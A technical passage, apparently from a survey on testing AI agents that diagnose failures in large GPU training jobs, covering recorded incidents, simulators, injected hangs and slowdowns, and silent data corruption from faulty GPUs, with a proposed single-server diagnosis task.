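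Missing data can also raise scores. If a recording contains call stacks for only three of 1,024 ranks, the agent has good reason to suspect those three. In *How we built a real-world evaluation platform for autonomous SRE agents*, Barton describes this effect at Datadog, which makes monitoring software. The company's early recordings of real incidents covered only the signals connected to the cause, and its agent did better on them than in real investigations.

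Datadog then added related components that had played no part in the failures to the recordings, and the pass rate fell by roughly 11%. The company could not recover expired telemetry, so it also had to discard many early cases, which reduced the number of cases by 35%. Barton says that the wider recordings made the results predictive of the agent's behaviour in production, but gives no figures. For a training cluster, the safest approach is to save the same data for every rank before anyone knows the cause of a failure.

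The tester should also return a clear "not recorded" message, so that the agent doesn't mistake a gap for evidence. Counting these messages gives a rough idea of how much the gaps matter. Suppose an agent solves 60 of 100 cases, fails 25 despite getting every answer it asked for, and fails 15 with at least one answer missing. With complete answers, it might have solved any number of those 15, so its score could have been between 60% and 75%. This range does not correct for hints, which may have helped with some of the 60.

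### Three ways to fill the gaps

The tester could record the results of likely probes in advance. For reads, this only takes a table of answers, because reading doesn't change the system. With 12 kinds of read for each of 1,024 ranks, the table would have 12,288 entries. Each probe that changes the system needs a new table of answers for whatever the agent asks next. A job on 1,024 GPUs uses 128 machines with eight GPUs each, so there are 128 ways to replace one machine and 8,128 ways to replace two. If every restart hung for ten minutes before the timeout, trying the 128 single replacements would occupy the cluster for more than 21 hours.

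The tester can sometimes combine branches. If a consistent fault in one machine is the cause, replacing any healthy machine should make no difference, so one recording could represent 127 of the replacements. This would be unsafe for intermittent faults or faults that depend on two machines together. There is little evidence of how well such a tree would work in practice, since none of the four recorded benchmarks that Fu and colleagues compare lets an agent change the system.

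An emulator could handle some of the remaining probes by running the real training code with the agent's change, but the results depend on starting from the right state. *MCP-Persona* (2026) tested a related idea by using code to imitate the tools of personal applications. A simulated tool may fail only because it lacks a record that existed in the real system, such as a user ID, so the researchers restored the exact state before each real call. The simulated tools' replies were about three times as similar to the real ones as those of a baseline that returned generic error messages.

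If an emulator had the state from the failed step, it could rerun the rank that returned early in the hang at collective 812, with a new log line to show which condition made it return. The emulator does not reproduce the hardware of a particular machine, so it could not show whether replacing that machine would help.

A language model could also generate a response when an agent asks for data the recording doesn't contain. In *OccuBench* (2026), a model generates every tool response and tracks the system's state only through the conversation. *Simulating Environments with Reasoning Models for Agent Training* (2025) reports that models can produce realistic feedback without access to the real system, but that feedback can still be wrong.

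*EnvSimBench* (Liu, Hui and colleagues, 2026) gave seven models the full state of a system and the code of a tool, then compared their predictions with the result of running the tool. The models predicted the resulting state correctly at least 99% of the time when the call changed nothing, but only 10% to 23% of the time when it changed something.

The models often gave the correct reply even when they predicted the wrong new state. Among calls that changed at least three things, four of the models got the reply exactly right in 50% to 64% of the cases where they got the new state wrong. An agent would see no sign of the error until a later reply contradicted the earlier one. Liu and colleagues ran these tests with the models' reasoning mode switched off, and newer models may do better.

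Even a more capable model wouldn't know what was never recorded. The models in EnvSimBench had the complete state, but if nobody saved a rank's call stack, a model asked for it has to make one up. The invented stack may give away the answer if the model knows it, or point to a different cause if it doesn't. It is safer to use a language model only for replies that don't affect the diagnosis, such as the error message for a mistyped command, and to return "not recorded" when any other data is missing.

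## Injecting node failures, hangs and slowdowns

Whether an agent investigates a live job or a recorded one, the tester needs a failure with a known cause. The most direct way to get one is to cause it on purpose, which is called fault injection.

Reliability engineers already inject faults to test services, a practice called chaos engineering. They first define a service's normal operation, for example by the number of requests it answers per second. Then they cause a failure and check whether the service stays within its normal range. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Douillard, Rush and colleagues, 2026) takes the idea from Basiri and colleagues (2016) and applies it to training runs.

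Chaos engineering tests whether a system withstands a failure, ideally without anyone noticing. An agent test checks whether the agent can find the cause, so the failure has to produce a symptom. If a training job drops a dead rank and carries on, it passes the chaos experiment but leaves the agent with little to explain. The tester may therefore have to switch off automatic recovery that a real cluster would use.

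### Six ways to break a training job

| Injection | What the job shows | What sets the affected rank apart |
|---|---|---|
| Kill a process | The other ranks wait at the next collective until the watchdog timeout | Its process has gone |
| Remove a machine | The same wait, with all of the machine's ranks missing | The scheduler has a record of the removal |
| Delay a rank before each collective | Every step takes longer on every rank | It spends the least time in collectives, and its computations take the usual time |
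| Limit a link | Collectives take longer on every rank | Its network card sends or receives slowly |
| Lower a GPU's clock speed | Every step takes longer on every rank | Its computations take longer |
| Skip a collective on one rank | The other ranks wait, or operations pair up wrongly | Its list of collectives is one short |

An agent can easily find a killed process by listing the processes on each machine and seeing which one is missing. A frozen process is harder to spot because it stays in the list and keeps its GPU memory. *CCL-D* froze processes to test Ant Group's tool of the same name, which diagnoses hangs and slowdowns.

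Removing a machine on a schedule imitates a cloud provider taking back rented capacity, often after a short warning. The symptom depends on how much the job can save in that time. *FAILBENCH* (Aljbab and Barrak, 2026) measured emergency saves on eight GPUs. A ring all-reduce job with 205 MB of state per rank needed about 0.9 seconds, while jobs with 2.5 to 2.7 GB per rank needed about 10 seconds. With a two-second warning, the first job could therefore stop cleanly, but the others would lose work.

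To slow a network link, a tester can use Linux to cap or delay ordinary traffic. But many training clusters use RDMA, which moves data directly between machines' memories and bypasses that part of the operating system. To slow RDMA traffic, the tester has to change settings on the network card or switch.

A skipped collective doesn't always cause a hang immediately. If one rank skips an all-reduce and the next all-reduce has the same type and size, NCCL can pair that rank's next operation with the one its peers are still waiting for. The job then continues, adding up gradients from different layers, until it reaches a pair of operations that don't match. The tester should record when the skip happened as well as when the job stopped, because a good diagnosis has to trace the failure to the skip.

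### FailBench: killed processes on eight GPUs

Aljbab and Barrak built FailBench to compare ways of surviving a crash. It runs small training jobs on eight V100 GPUs in two machines and kills one rank, two ranks at once, or three ranks at 30-second intervals. The jobs train either an image model or a stack of layers like those in a language model.

Aljbab and Barrak first killed one rank in jobs with no recovery mechanism. Six of the eight configurations stopped completely, including those that used data, tensor and pipeline parallelism. The surviving ranks took 600 to 615 seconds to report a failure, close to PyTorch's ten-minute watchdog limit. When the researchers lowered the limit to 120 and then 30 seconds on one configuration, detection took 120.03 and 30.01 seconds. Setting the NCCL_TIMEOUT environment variable had no effect, because PyTorch fixes the limit when it creates the process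 group.

The shorter, 30-second limit would save a tester nine and a half minutes of waiting per episode. But the watchdog also ends the surviving processes, and in FailBench it did so before their Python code could log any recovery. An agent would therefore have only 30 seconds to read call stacks from the hung job, unless the tester saves them first.

The other two configurations kept training. In one, a central process collects gradients and waits at most five seconds for each round. Losing one of the seven workers cut throughput by 13.7%, close to the expected one-seventh.

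In the other, called gossip training, each rank averages its parameters only with its neighbours. Total throughput rose by 17.9% after the kill, from 85.4 to 100.7 samples per second, although the runs varied widely. The dead rank's two neighbours had one fewer partner to wait for and ran twice as fast, but the loss fell no faster than in healthy runs. An agent that watched only samples per second could mistake this fault for an improvement.

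FailBench gives stronger evidence about which jobs stop than about how quickly they recover. It covers 133 workable combinations of configuration, recovery method and kill schedule, but Aljbab and Barrak saw the job recover or continue in only 10 of them. For the other 123, they calculated a minimum recovery time because FailBench can't rebuild a process group after a crash. When they measured the restore step separately, it took 20% to 120% longer than calculated.

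### GF-Bench: finding faults in the logs of two GPUs

*When Log Parsing Removes What Matters* (Cui, Tian and colleagues, 2026) introduces GF-Bench, which tests whether a program can detect a fault from NCCL's logs. The benchmark's workload only imitates training. In each step, two A40 GPUs do some light arithmetic, pause for a fixed time and then perform an all-reduce.

The dataset has 220 runs. In 60 of them, one rank reaches a chosen step and requests memory until its GPU has none left. In another 60, one rank becomes a straggler by waiting a fixed time before every collective. The remaining 100 are healthy. Cui and colleagues repeated each setting ten times and kept half the runs for testing.

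Three older detection programs, trained on healthy runs, found one fault between them. Cui and colleagues also tried GPT-5.4, after shortening the logs with Drain, a standard parser that replaces changing values with wildcards. Given one example of each kind of run, GPT-5.4 caught all 30 stragglers in the test set but none of the 30 memory failures, and it raised no false alarms. Its F1 score, which combines the share of faults found with the share of alarms that are correct, was 0.667. A program that called all 110 test runs faulty would have scored 0.706, because 60 of them were faulty, but it would also have raised 50 false alarms.

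With the original logs, GPT-5.4 caught 29 of the 30 faults of each kind, again with no false alarms, and its F1 score rose to 0.983. The input was nine times as long, and each run cost about 10 cents instead of 1. Cui and colleagues examined one memory failure to see why the original log helped. The healthy rank had written a shutdown message and the failed rank had not. Drain had replaced the rank numbers with wildcards, so the parsed log didn't show whose message was missing. Summarising logs before giving them to an agent could remove the decisive evidence in the same way.

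It is less clear how GPT-5.4 recognised the stragglers. The logs have no timestamps, so they don't show delays directly, and the model may have picked up some other difference between the two sets of runs. GF-Bench also tests only whether a model can tell that a run is faulty. Even if it tested the harder question of which rank is faulty, a random guess would be right half the time because there are only two ranks.

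### Failure schedules for clusters too large to build

Douillard and colleagues at Google studied what frequent failures do to a job on a million chips, which neither benchmark can show. They simulated the failures and trained a real model as if those failures had happened.

The training method Decoupled DiLoCo divides the chips among several learners, each of which trains its own copy of the model. The learners regularly send pieces of their copies to a central process, which combines whatever has arrived and sends the result back. If one learner fails, the others keep training.

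A simulator produces the failure schedule as follows.

1. It scales up from one failure per chip per year, the rate that Douillard and colleagues chose. For 1.2 million chips, this gives a failure about every 26 seconds.
2. For each training step, it draws the number of failing chips from a Poisson distribution, which describes how many independent events occur in a given time at a constant average rate.
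3. A failed chip takes its whole slice, a group of chips that work as a unit, out of the job. The simulator draws the repair time from an exponentiated Weibull distribution, a flexible curve that allows for many short repairs and a few long ones.
4. It adds a fixed time, in the tens of seconds, whenever the job has to shrink or grow.

The result is a tape that lists what happens to each learner at each step. The real training run then follows the tape, using on the order of a thousand chips. When a simulated slice fails, the run reduces the data in that step by the same proportion, so no real chip has to break. The training run shows how the failures affect learning, and the simulator calculates the goodput, which is the share of allocated cluster time spent on useful training steps.

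| Training method | Goodput, 150,000 chips | Goodput, 1.2 million chips | Goodput, 2.4 million chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary data parallelism | 72% | 27% | 18% |
| Data parallelism that can shrink and grow | 88% | 58% | 40% |
| Decoupled DiLoCo, 8 learners | 98% | 88% | 80% |
| Decoupled DiLoCo, 16 learners | 99% | 93% | 86% |

Splitting the job among $M$ learners has about the same effect on goodput as using $M$ times fewer chips, so 8 learners on 1.2 million chips have about the same goodput as one job on 150,000. A 5-billion-parameter model trained with 8 learners had the same average score on text benchmarks, 69.8, without failures and with the failures expected on 1.2 million chips.

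One failure per chip per year is a harsh assumption, as Douillard and colleagues acknowledge. Interruptions in Llama 3's training occurred at a rate of roughly one per GPU every six years. At that rate, 1.2 million chips would fail about every two and a half minutes instead of every 26 seconds. Google's chips may not fail as often as Meta's GPUs did, so the table is better for comparing the methods than for estimating the goodput of any real cluster.

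The team also simulated spare capacity that comes and goes in a day–night cycle, which is a mild form of preemption. A job with four permanent learners temporarily grew to as many as 16 and finished in 62% of the usual time, compared with 80% for data parallelism with the same extra capacity.

The tape is the most useful part of this work for agent tests, because replaying it reproduces the training run bit for bit, so every agent could face the same failures at the same steps. But the tape contains only absences and slowdowns, with no error messages or broken parts behind them, so the tester would have to supply a cause and its evidence. The tape's events are also fixed in advance. If it removes a learner at step 400, it will do so even if the agent has already replaced the machine that was supposed to fail.

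Two other simulators model failures without training anything. *SPARe* (Lee, Chen and colleagues, 2026) simulates 600,000 H100 GPUs with a failure every five minutes on average, a rate extrapolated from Llama 3. If each chip failed once a year, a cluster of that size would have a failure every 53 seconds. In SPARe, groups of GPUs hold copies of each other's data so that surviving groups can take over a failed group's work. This method cut simulated training time by 40% to 52% compared with repeating every calculation in full.

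Lee and colleagues draw the time between failures from a Weibull distribution in which failures tend to cluster. With their settings, the chance of another failure within a minute is 27%, compared with 18% if failures occurred at a constant rate. A tester who wants faults to overlap realistically should account for this clustering.

Unlike the other two, *AIReSim* (Pattabiraman, Patel and Lin, 2026) accounts for diagnosis going wrong. In its simulated cluster, 15% of servers fail repeatedly, repairs don't always work, and a diagnosis may identify no server or the wrong one. Yet varying the chance of reaching a diagnosis from 60% to 100% had little effect on how long a job on 4,096 servers took to finish. The time needed to restart after each failure mattered much more.

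The AIReSim paper attributes the small effect to plentiful spare servers and quick repairs, but its settings are hypothetical. AIReSim also has no separate setting for diagnosis time. Better diagnosis would matter a great deal if engineers spent two days looking for a fault while the job sat idle.

### Checking diagnostic tools with injected faults

Companies inject faults to check their own diagnostic tools, and an agent test can reuse both their faults and their scoring. In the largest such check, at Meta, Salpekar and colleagues injected roughly 1,500 hangs across dozens of jobs, each running on hundreds of GPUs.

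Meta's tool traces which operations and GPUs are holding up others. If an all-reduce across the whole job can't start because a smaller all-reduce in one tensor-parallel group hasn't finished, the tool checks the smaller one. If seven of that group's eight GPUs have joined, it names the server of the eighth. The tool collects data from every GPU every 5 to 20 seconds and completes its analysis in less than 5 seconds, even on jobs of more than 32,000 GPUs.

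Its success rate was 97.8%. In the remaining hangs, about 33, the right server was only one of a few candidates, usually because the data didn't show whether the sender or the receiver was at fault. The test included enough hangs that chance alone would shift the result by less than one percentage point. The bigger uncertainty is how closely the injected hangs resembled those that occur naturally in Meta's jobs. A tester should decide in advance how to score an agent that names both the sender and the receiver, since the evidence may not support a more precise answer.

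CCL-D covers slowdowns as well as hangs, and it has a simple way of separating slow computation from slow communication. It compares how long each rank spends in a collective:

$$P = \frac{T_{\max} - T_{\min}}{T_{\max} - T_{\text{base}}}$$

Here $T_{\max}$ and $T_{\min}$ are the longest and shortest times among the ranks, and $T_{\text{base}}$ is the normal time. In the earlier ring of 1,024 ranks, a healthy all-reduce lasts 50 milliseconds. If one GPU arrives 360 milliseconds late, its peers spend 410 milliseconds in the collective but the late GPU spends 50, so $P$ is 1. If a link is slow, every rank spends 410 milliseconds and $P$ is 0. The step takes equally long in both cases, but the times on individual ranks distinguish the two causes. CCL-D attributes the slowdown to computation when $P$ is above about 0.6 and to communication when it is below about 0.4.

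In a test on 16 GPUs, CCL-D identified the responsible rank for every type of injected fault: frozen processes, mismatched collectives, failed hardware, lowered clock speeds, unstable links and artificial delays. A competing tool, Greyhound, recognised slow computation caused by a lowered clock speed but missed it when the cause was garbage collection, in which Python pauses a program to clear unused memory. A team that had injected only lowered clock speeds would have concluded that Greyhound could handle slow computation in general. An agent test that produces all its stragglers in one way could lead to the same mistake.

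CCL-D then went into production on jobs of 16 to 4,000 GPUs. In the month before, engineers located eight hangs and slowdowns, taking an average of 47 hours for a hang and 74 for a slowdown. In the month after, CCL-D located 28, taking an average of about six minutes for a hang and two for a slowdown. The two months had different failures, so some of the speedup may be luck. Only three of the 36 cases involved more than 2,048 GPUs.

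SCOUT, by Wang, identifies suspect ranks by majority vote. It compares ranks that hold the same part of the model in different data-parallel copies, and marks as suspect any rank that differs from most of the others. In an eight-rank job with four copies of a model, each split across two ranks, ranks 0, 2, 4 and 6 hold the same part. If rank 4 skips a collective, SCOUT flags it because the other three did not. If ranks 0, 2 and 4 all skip the same collective, SCOUT would flag rank 6, which is healthy. If all four slow down equally, SCOUT would not detect the slowdown.

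Wang defends the majority rule with production reports, including one from ByteDance that only one or two machines are typically faulty in a job of 9,600 GPUs. That is a reasonable basis for a tool, but if a tester always injects one fault at a time, the rule will always hold, and the tester can't learn what happens when it fails. Such tests would also favor an agent that simply looks for the machine that differs from the rest.

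### How injected faults differ from production faults

Killing and freezing a process are the easiest faults to inject, but they reproduce a less common kind of hang, in which a rank never enters the collective. Over a year in Ant Group's clusters, this kind made up 11.8% of hangs, while mismatched collectives caused 58.9% and hardware faults caused 29.3%. Slow computation caused 81.8% of slowdowns. Mismatched collectives and slow computation together caused about two thirds of all hangs and slowdowns. Testers can produce both on healthy GPUs, so they have little reason to rely mainly on kills.

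An injected fault of the right type can still behave differently from the original. Small health checks missed the GPU that Xi and colleagues investigated because it overheated only under the full training load. If a tester locks a healthy GPU at the same 900 MHz, it is slow all the time, so a small check will probably find it. The tester could make the fault as hard to detect as the original by lowering the clock speed only after several minutes of heavy work.

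Intermittent faults also affect a larger share of steps in larger jobs. Suppose garbage collection pauses each rank at random, once in 1,000 steps on average. In a job on two GPUs, 0.2% of steps contain a pause, and an agent could dismiss them as noise. In a job on 1,024 GPUs, 64% of steps do ($1 - 0.999^{1024}$). Most steps are then slow, but the delay comes from a different rank each time and no machine is faulty. GF-Bench's stragglers, which wait before every collective, are much easier to trace. A tester can imitate the larger job on a small one by delaying a randomly chosen rank in 64% of steps.

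Simultaneous faults are easy to inject but hard to make realistic. In the jobs that stopped, FailBench's three kills all fell within the ten-minute watchdog limit, so an agent would see one timeout and three dead ranks. But the kills were unrelated. On a real cluster, three machines that disappear within a minute may share a switch or power supply, and an agent that only lists the machines would miss that cause. Poisson schedules have the same limitation because they treat every chip as independent. A tester can correct for this by choosing a shared part and then failing everything that depends on it.

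FailBench also produced an unplanned hang. When Aljbab and Barrak combined a 2.6 GB model with a recovery method that copies each rank's state to a neighbour, all three runs froze at an all-reduce before the injector had acted. They suspect that the copying and the training issued communications in conflicting orders, but they haven't ruled out a memory shortage. A hang like this is closer to what engineers face in production than any of the planned kills, and it could become a good test case once someone confirms the cause.

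## Injecting silent data corruption

A dead or slow rank shows that something is wrong with a job, but when a GPU miscalculates, the job can continue at full speed with wrong numbers. To test whether an agent can find that GPU, a tester needs either a defective GPU, which is rare and unpredictable, or a healthy one and software that deliberately corrupts its results.

Faulty arithmetic raises no error because the hardware has nothing to check the result against. GPU memory stores check bits that show when a saved number has changed, but as Altenbernd and colleagues point out, these can't detect an error made during a calculation. The GPU saves the wrong answer with check bits that match it. *SDCs in the Wild* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studied 23 defective GPUs from ByteDance's clusters and found that their error counters, clock speeds and temperatures looked like those of healthy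 GPUs.

Sometimes an error does appear later, in the wrong place. In one ByteDance job, a GPU made a mistake while assigning pieces of text to experts, and the program stopped a few lines later because two arrays had incompatible sizes. The code at that line was correct, but the error message made the hardware fault look like a software bug.

### One flipped bit in a bfloat16 number

Many training jobs do their arithmetic in bfloat16, a 16-bit number format with one sign bit $s$, eight exponent bits and seven fraction bits. If the exponent bits read as the whole number $E$ and the fraction bits as $F$, the value of an ordinary number is

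$$(-1)^s \times 2^{E-127} \times \left(1 + \frac{F}{128}\right)$$

For 0.5, $E$ is 126 (01111110 in binary) and $F$ is 0. Flipping the top exponent bit changes $E$ to 254, and the number becomes $2^{127}$, or about $1.7 \times 10^{38}$. Flipping the lowest fraction bit changes $F$ to 1, and the number becomes about 0.504.

Suppose the number is used in a matrix multiplication that calculates a weight's gradient. The GPU multiplies it by 0.0002 and adds the product to thousands of others, and the correct total is 0.01. With the exponent flip, the total is about $3.4 \times 10^{34}$, and the other products are too small to affect it. With the fraction flip, the total rises by less than 0.000001. Neighbouring bfloat16 numbers near 0.01 are about 0.00006 apart, so rounding the total to bfloat16 will usually remove the error.

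The ranks then average their gradients. With 1,024 ranks, this reduces the large error to $3.3 \times 10^{31}$, which is still enormous. If the small error changed the rounded result, averaging reduces it to about 0.00000006.

Before updating the weights, most training programs clip the gradients, which means scaling them all down if their overall size (the norm) exceeds a limit. Computing the norm requires squaring each gradient, and the square of $3.3 \times 10^{31}$ is too large for the usual 32-bit format, so the norm becomes infinite. Dividing the limit by infinity gives a scaling factor of zero, which sets every gradient to zero. Altenbernd and colleagues saw this happen on a single GPU. In the example, the work of all 1,024 ranks is lost for that step, and the optimizer moves the weights using only what it has stored from earlier gradients. Even the largest possible error therefore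 doesn't produce an enormous weight, and the only sign of it is an infinite norm in the log.

A smaller error can do more damage to an individual weight. If the averaged gradient is $10^{10}$, the norm is finite, and clipping to a limit of 1 leaves the corrupted gradient at 1 and almost erases the others. The AdamW optimizer moves each weight by the learning rate times $m/\sqrt{v}$, where $m$ is a running average of the gradient and $v$ is a running average of its square. With the settings that Altenbernd and colleagues used, a gradient of 1 after a series of tiny ones gives

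$$\frac{m}{\sqrt{v}} \approx \frac{0.1}{\sqrt{0.001}} \approx 3.2$$

The weight immediately moves by about three times the learning rate, and by about 32 times that rate in total as $m$ decays over the following steps. Because $v$ takes hundreds of steps to halve, the weight responds weakly to correct gradients.

The fraction flip triggers none of this. At most, it makes one weight differ slightly from its value in a healthy run, and every later step builds on the altered weight.

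### Three levels of injection

| Level | What the injector changes | What it preserves | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tensor | Numbers in a finished array | The error pattern that the tester supplies | Little beyond ordinary training |
| Instruction | A number just before a GPU instruction uses it | How the error spreads through the rest of the calculation | A small slowdown and a specialised tool |
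| Circuit description | A signal inside a simulated GPU | Which values, bits and positions a defect corrupts | Too slow for training a model |

Tensor injection needs only a few lines of training code, but Altenbernd and colleagues avoided it because its errors don't spread realistically through a calculation. Instead, they used NVIDIA's NVBit tool to insert code around matrix-multiply instructions. This code flips a bit in an input just before the instruction runs and restores it afterwards, so only that instruction uses the corrupted value.

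In *The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption*, Tung, Huang and colleagues (2026) fixed individual signals at 0 or 1 in a simulation of an NVIDIA data-centre GPU to find out what a physical defect does. The work took more than three million simulator-hours, even with a reduced version of the GPU and only 63 short test programs.

About half of the 600 million wrong values were zeros. Only 1% were NaN or infinity, which training programs usually check for. The rest were plausible numbers with flipped bits, and fewer than 40% of these had only one bit flipped. Fraction bits changed more often than exponent bits, and the errors appeared at regular intervals in memory. A tester who flips one random bit at one random position would miss most of these features. The share of zeros may be specific to the set-up, because the output memory started at zero. In a real job, a skipped write could leave an old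 number there instead.

*LLM-PRISM* (Tyagi, Hukerikar and colleagues, 2026) combines circuit simulation with tensor injection. Tyagi and colleagues recorded more than 6,000 error patterns from simulated circuits and reproduced them in the tensors of real training runs. The corruption is more realistic as a result, and training still runs at close to normal speed. However, they favoured single-bit flips, which Tung and colleagues found to be the minority.

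### What injected errors did to training

Altenbernd and colleagues trained Llama-style models with 60 million, 350 million and 1.3 billion parameters on one GPU. In the smallest model, they flipped each of the 32 bits in a register that holds two bfloat16 numbers. Only flips in exponent bits measurably changed the loss. The location of the faulty unit within the GPU made little difference, so a tester doesn't need to vary it.

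The stage of the calculation mattered much more. Errors in the forward pass rarely changed the final loss, while errors in the backward pass corrupted gradients directly. Some backward errors raised the gradient norm from its usual value of about 2 to $10^{19}$ or infinity.

The loss also depended on how often errors occurred. After 1,000 steps, it was 4.30 in a healthy run. With one particularly harmful kind of error, it was 7.38 if the error occurred in every step, 4.77 if it occurred in one step out of ten, 4.33 for one in a hundred, and 4.30 for one in a thousand.

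In longer runs of 10,000 steps, with an error about every 100 steps, the final loss rose from 3.50 to 3.61 in the smallest model and from 3.26 to 3.34 in the largest. On average, each error set training back by 30 to 40 steps. The errors were deliberately harmful, so these figures are a poor guide to the effect of a typical one.

In *TrainSDC*, Xia, Xu and colleagues (2026) looked more closely at which errors fade. They trained two models of about 130 million parameters and corrupted the output of one component at a time in 1% of steps. Each injection flipped four random bits in each of 100,000 numbers. They measured the largest change in the loss and the change that remained at the end.

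Errors in a model's queries and keys, which determine how much each word influences the others, barely moved the loss at first but left the largest change at the end. Errors in the values that attention combines, and in the feed-forward layers, caused a large jump in the loss that mostly faded. In the backward pass, errors in most components did similar damage. An agent that investigates the largest spike first could therefore overlook the error that did the most lasting harm.

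Xia and colleagues found lasting harm from forward-pass errors, while Altenbernd and colleagues found almost none. This may be because Xia and colleagues corrupted far more numbers at once and could detect smaller effects. The final losses of their healthy runs differed by less than 0.0005, compared with a normal variation of 0.006 in the study by Altenbernd and colleagues.

Xia and colleagues also tested Llama 3.2-1B and Qwen3-0.6B, making 813 injections over 814 steps. When each injection corrupted 10 numbers, training finished with a loss about 0.02 too high, and checking for NaN or infinity made no difference. When each injection corrupted 100,000 numbers, unprotected training broke down completely.

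Neither study counts how many individual errors faded. The closest evidence comes from Tyagi and colleagues, who did 7,664 runs of small GPT-2 models on 16 GPUs. Depending on the model and number format, 57% to 76% of runs ended with perplexity, a measure of prediction error, within 1% of the healthy result. For the smaller model in bfloat16, 26.9% of runs crashed and 6.3% finished with a measurably different model.

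They also found that errors in weight gradients did little harm, partly because averaging across 16 GPUs diluted them. Averaging gives little protection against very large errors, since an error of $10^{31}$ is still huge after being divided by 16. In some runs, the loss stayed normal while the weights moved steadily away from those of a healthy run, and these models did slightly worse on language tests.

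### What real defects did

Ma and colleagues saw the same kind of drift on their 15 faulty machines. They ran identical training on each one and on a healthy machine. The software was deterministic, so healthy hardware always produced the same bits from the same inputs, and any difference came from a defect. To examine one layer at a time, they overwrote the faulty machine's results with the healthy ones before the next layer began.

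Error rates varied enormously between machines. On one, almost 3% of the values from the forward attention calculation were wrong. On another, the only errors were in the backward pass of the feed-forward layers, where about one value in 135 trillion was wrong. The resulting gradient error never exceeded 5.1% of the gradients' overall size. In pretraining, the weights drifted at similar rates on most machines, regardless of their error rates.

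The similar rates suggest that once an error slightly changes the course of training, the gap between runs grows on its own. Drift is therefore good evidence that two supposedly identical runs diverged, but it doesn't reliably indicate how severe the defect is. Injected errors also cause drift, and Altenbernd and colleagues saw the weights change even in runs whose loss stayed normal.

A normal loss did not always mean the model was safe. When Ma and colleagues fine-tuned a model to answer questions, the loss on one faulty machine jumped near the end, and the model's accuracy on that task was zero, compared with 90.8% on a healthy machine.

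Errors from real defects differed from random bit flips mainly in when they occurred. One of Ma and colleagues' machines trained correctly for 450 steps before the model's weights began to drift. *Safeguarding LLM Training at Scale* (Lei, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a defective GPU at ByteDance that ran the same small training job 50 times and produced a different loss only once. The GPU made errors only when the inputs were within certain ranges.

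Errors can also depend on the number format. Zheng and colleagues tested four GPUs that multiplied matrices correctly in bfloat16 but made errors in other formats. Lei and colleagues, however, found a GPU with a bfloat16 defect in one of its matrix units. Its errors came in groups of four at regular intervals, and this pattern, which random bit flips would not have produced, helped the engineers find the faulty unit.

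A small model may also fail to trigger the defect. In *Connecting the Impact of Silent Data Corruption With Different Training Characteristics*, Pei, Lausen and Karypis (2025) found that one machine made errors on a model with a layer width of 2,048 but not on one with a width of 1,024. Another machine produced NaNs only at a width of 6,144. Skipping the steps with NaNs did not save that run because the gradients had already begun to explode.

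Measuring a defect can hide it. One of Ma and colleagues' machines made errors far less often when they compared every layer, probably because the extra communication left the chips less busy. Zheng and colleagues saw error rates fall on two GPUs when they added detailed monitoring. A bit flip that software triggers on a schedule doesn't reproduce this effect, because it occurs however closely an agent monitors the hardware.

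These differences can affect test scores. Zheng and colleagues' diagnostic system, SDCHunter, found all the confirmed defective GPUs in recorded production cases but only 91% of injected faults. A score on one set may therefore not carry over to the other. The comparison doesn't prove that injected faults are harder to find, because the recorded cases included only defects that engineers had confirmed.

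### Seven machines at Meta

Salpekar and colleagues describe 37 numerical interruptions to Meta's job that came from seven machines. These machines stopped the job about five times each on average, and some investigations took days.

The 32 enormous parameters all belonged to a single expert in one layer and had jumped by more than $10^7$. The engineers looked up which server held that part of the model, then confirmed the fault with diagnostic tools. GPUs normally run threads in groups of 32, so one such group may have written all the bad values, although Salpekar and colleagues don't say so.

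The location of a damaged weight identifies the faulty server only if the corruption has stayed on that server. Once an all-reduce has spread a bad gradient, weights on other servers are damaged too.

For these harder cases, Meta built a test that runs on one server at a time. Each server trains on the same data for the same number of steps, then saves a checkpoint. The test turns off optimised attention, makes NVIDIA's neural-network library use deterministic methods, and disables the feature that chooses the fastest method at run time. Healthy servers should then produce identical checkpoints, so engineers compare the same rank's checkpoint across many servers and look for outliers.

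A server with errors in FlashAttention might pass Meta's test, which turns off optimised routines of that kind. Lei and colleagues found such errors in three of the eight faulty machines they examined.

It may also need many repetitions. If a defect shows up in one run in 50, as in Lei and colleagues' example, it would take 149 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once.

### A diagnosis task based on Meta's cases

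A tester could build a similar case with one eight-GPU server. Each GPU trains a copy of the same model, and one of them sometimes miscalculates. The agent learns that a block of weights has jumped, or that the model's test results have worsened. It receives:

- the loss and gradient norm at every step
- several checkpoints from before and after the problem
- a map showing which GPU ran each rank and which rank held each part of the model
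- the source code, data order and random seeds
- ordinary hardware logs, which show nothing wrong.

The agent can then choose among several comparisons, each of which uses part of a fixed budget of GPU time.

1. It can subtract one checkpoint from another to find the weights that changed abnormally and the period in which they did so.
2. It can repeat that period from the earlier checkpoint. ByteDance engineers did this ten times after one loss spike. At least six runs spiked, at different steps, which suggested a hardware fault. A bug in the code would normally reappear at the same step.
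3. It can give two GPUs the same batch and compare their results bit by bit. SDCHunter does this on a large scale by splitting a job into two halves that process identical data.
4. It can move the suspect rank to another GPU. If the errors stay with the original GPU, the hardware is probably at fault. If they move with the rank, the data or code is more likely.
5. It can run Meta's single-server test, adapted to one GPU at a time.

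For a full answer, the agent should name the faulty GPU, the earliest corrupted step and the first wrong array, and cite a comparison that rules out a software cause. The tester should score these parts separately, since finding the GPU is enough to resume training.

Some cases should have no defective GPU. Lei and colleagues' monitoring once raised an alarm caused by a software bug, which had read illegal input and written outside an array. Other cases should include loss spikes from causes such as a high learning rate, and a job in which a network change altered the order in which GPUs add their gradients. Rounding then gives slightly different totals even on healthy hardware, so an agent that treats any difference as a defect would fail.

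An injected fault must behave like a real hardware fault. It must be tied to a physical GPU, not a rank number, or it would follow the rank when the agent moves it to another GPU. It should depend on the operation and the input values, occur only some of the time, and use error patterns from circuit simulation. It must also stay active while the agent runs its comparisons. Altenbernd et al. and Xia et al. switched injection off when they repeated a step, which was reasonable for testing a recovery method. In a diagnosis test, switching it off would give the agent a correct result to compare against every time.

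### What fits on one machine

All of this fits on one server, provided that every rank does its own calculations. That rules out PyTorch's fake process group.

Finding faulty hardware is harder in a large fleet than on a single machine. On a machine with eight GPUs, a random guess has a one-in-eight chance of picking the faulty one. A job on 32,000 GPUs uses about 4,000 servers, so Meta's seven bad servers were fewer than 0.2% of the total. A check that wrongly flagged 1% of healthy servers would produce about 40 false alarms.

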